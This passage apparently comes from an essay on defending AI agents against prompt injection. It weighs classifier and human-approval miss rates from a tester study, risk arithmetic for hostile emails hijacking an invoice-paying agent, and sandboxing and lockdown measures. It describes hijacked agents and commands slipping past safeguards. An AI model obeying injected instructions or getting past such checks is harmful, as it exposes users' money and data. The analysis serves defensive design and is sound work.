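The tester study allows a rough check of a different pair, a classifier and a person. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If people's failures had been independent of auto mode's, people would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused six. Adding human approval to auto mode would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110, and the commands auto mode missed seem to have been unusually hard for people to catch too.

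### Is the worst outcome tolerable at any rate?

Suppose the invoice agent's guards let through one hostile email in 10,000, the agent receives 1,000 such emails a year, and a successful one costs $300,000. The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 9.5%, and the expected loss is about $30,000. A large company might accept that if the agent saves it more than it expects to lose. If the same failure exposed every customer's bank details, the company might refuse the risk even at one in a million, because it could not recover the data or absorb the consequences.

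Even after the 6,000 emails failed, Willison advised against running a production system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Rehberger's case led him to recommend a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials, so that a hijacked agent has little to steal.

The companies that rely most on guards also make exceptions for the worst cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice depends on reviewers being more careful than most of the 1,053 testers, which is more likely if they see three requests a day instead of 300. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for narrower access, Lockdown Mode, which limits or turns off features such as live web browsing, Deep Research and Agent Mode. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users, but labels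 some network features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove the labels once protections improve enough for general use.

More robust models make architecture matter less where mistakes do little harm. An agent that drafts replies and edits files with saved copies can reasonably rely on training and a classifier, since the user can undo most failures. For payments, the company could keep the same protections but also limit the agent to paying accounts on file. A clerk would then only need to approve new accounts, after calling the supplier on a number from the company's own records.
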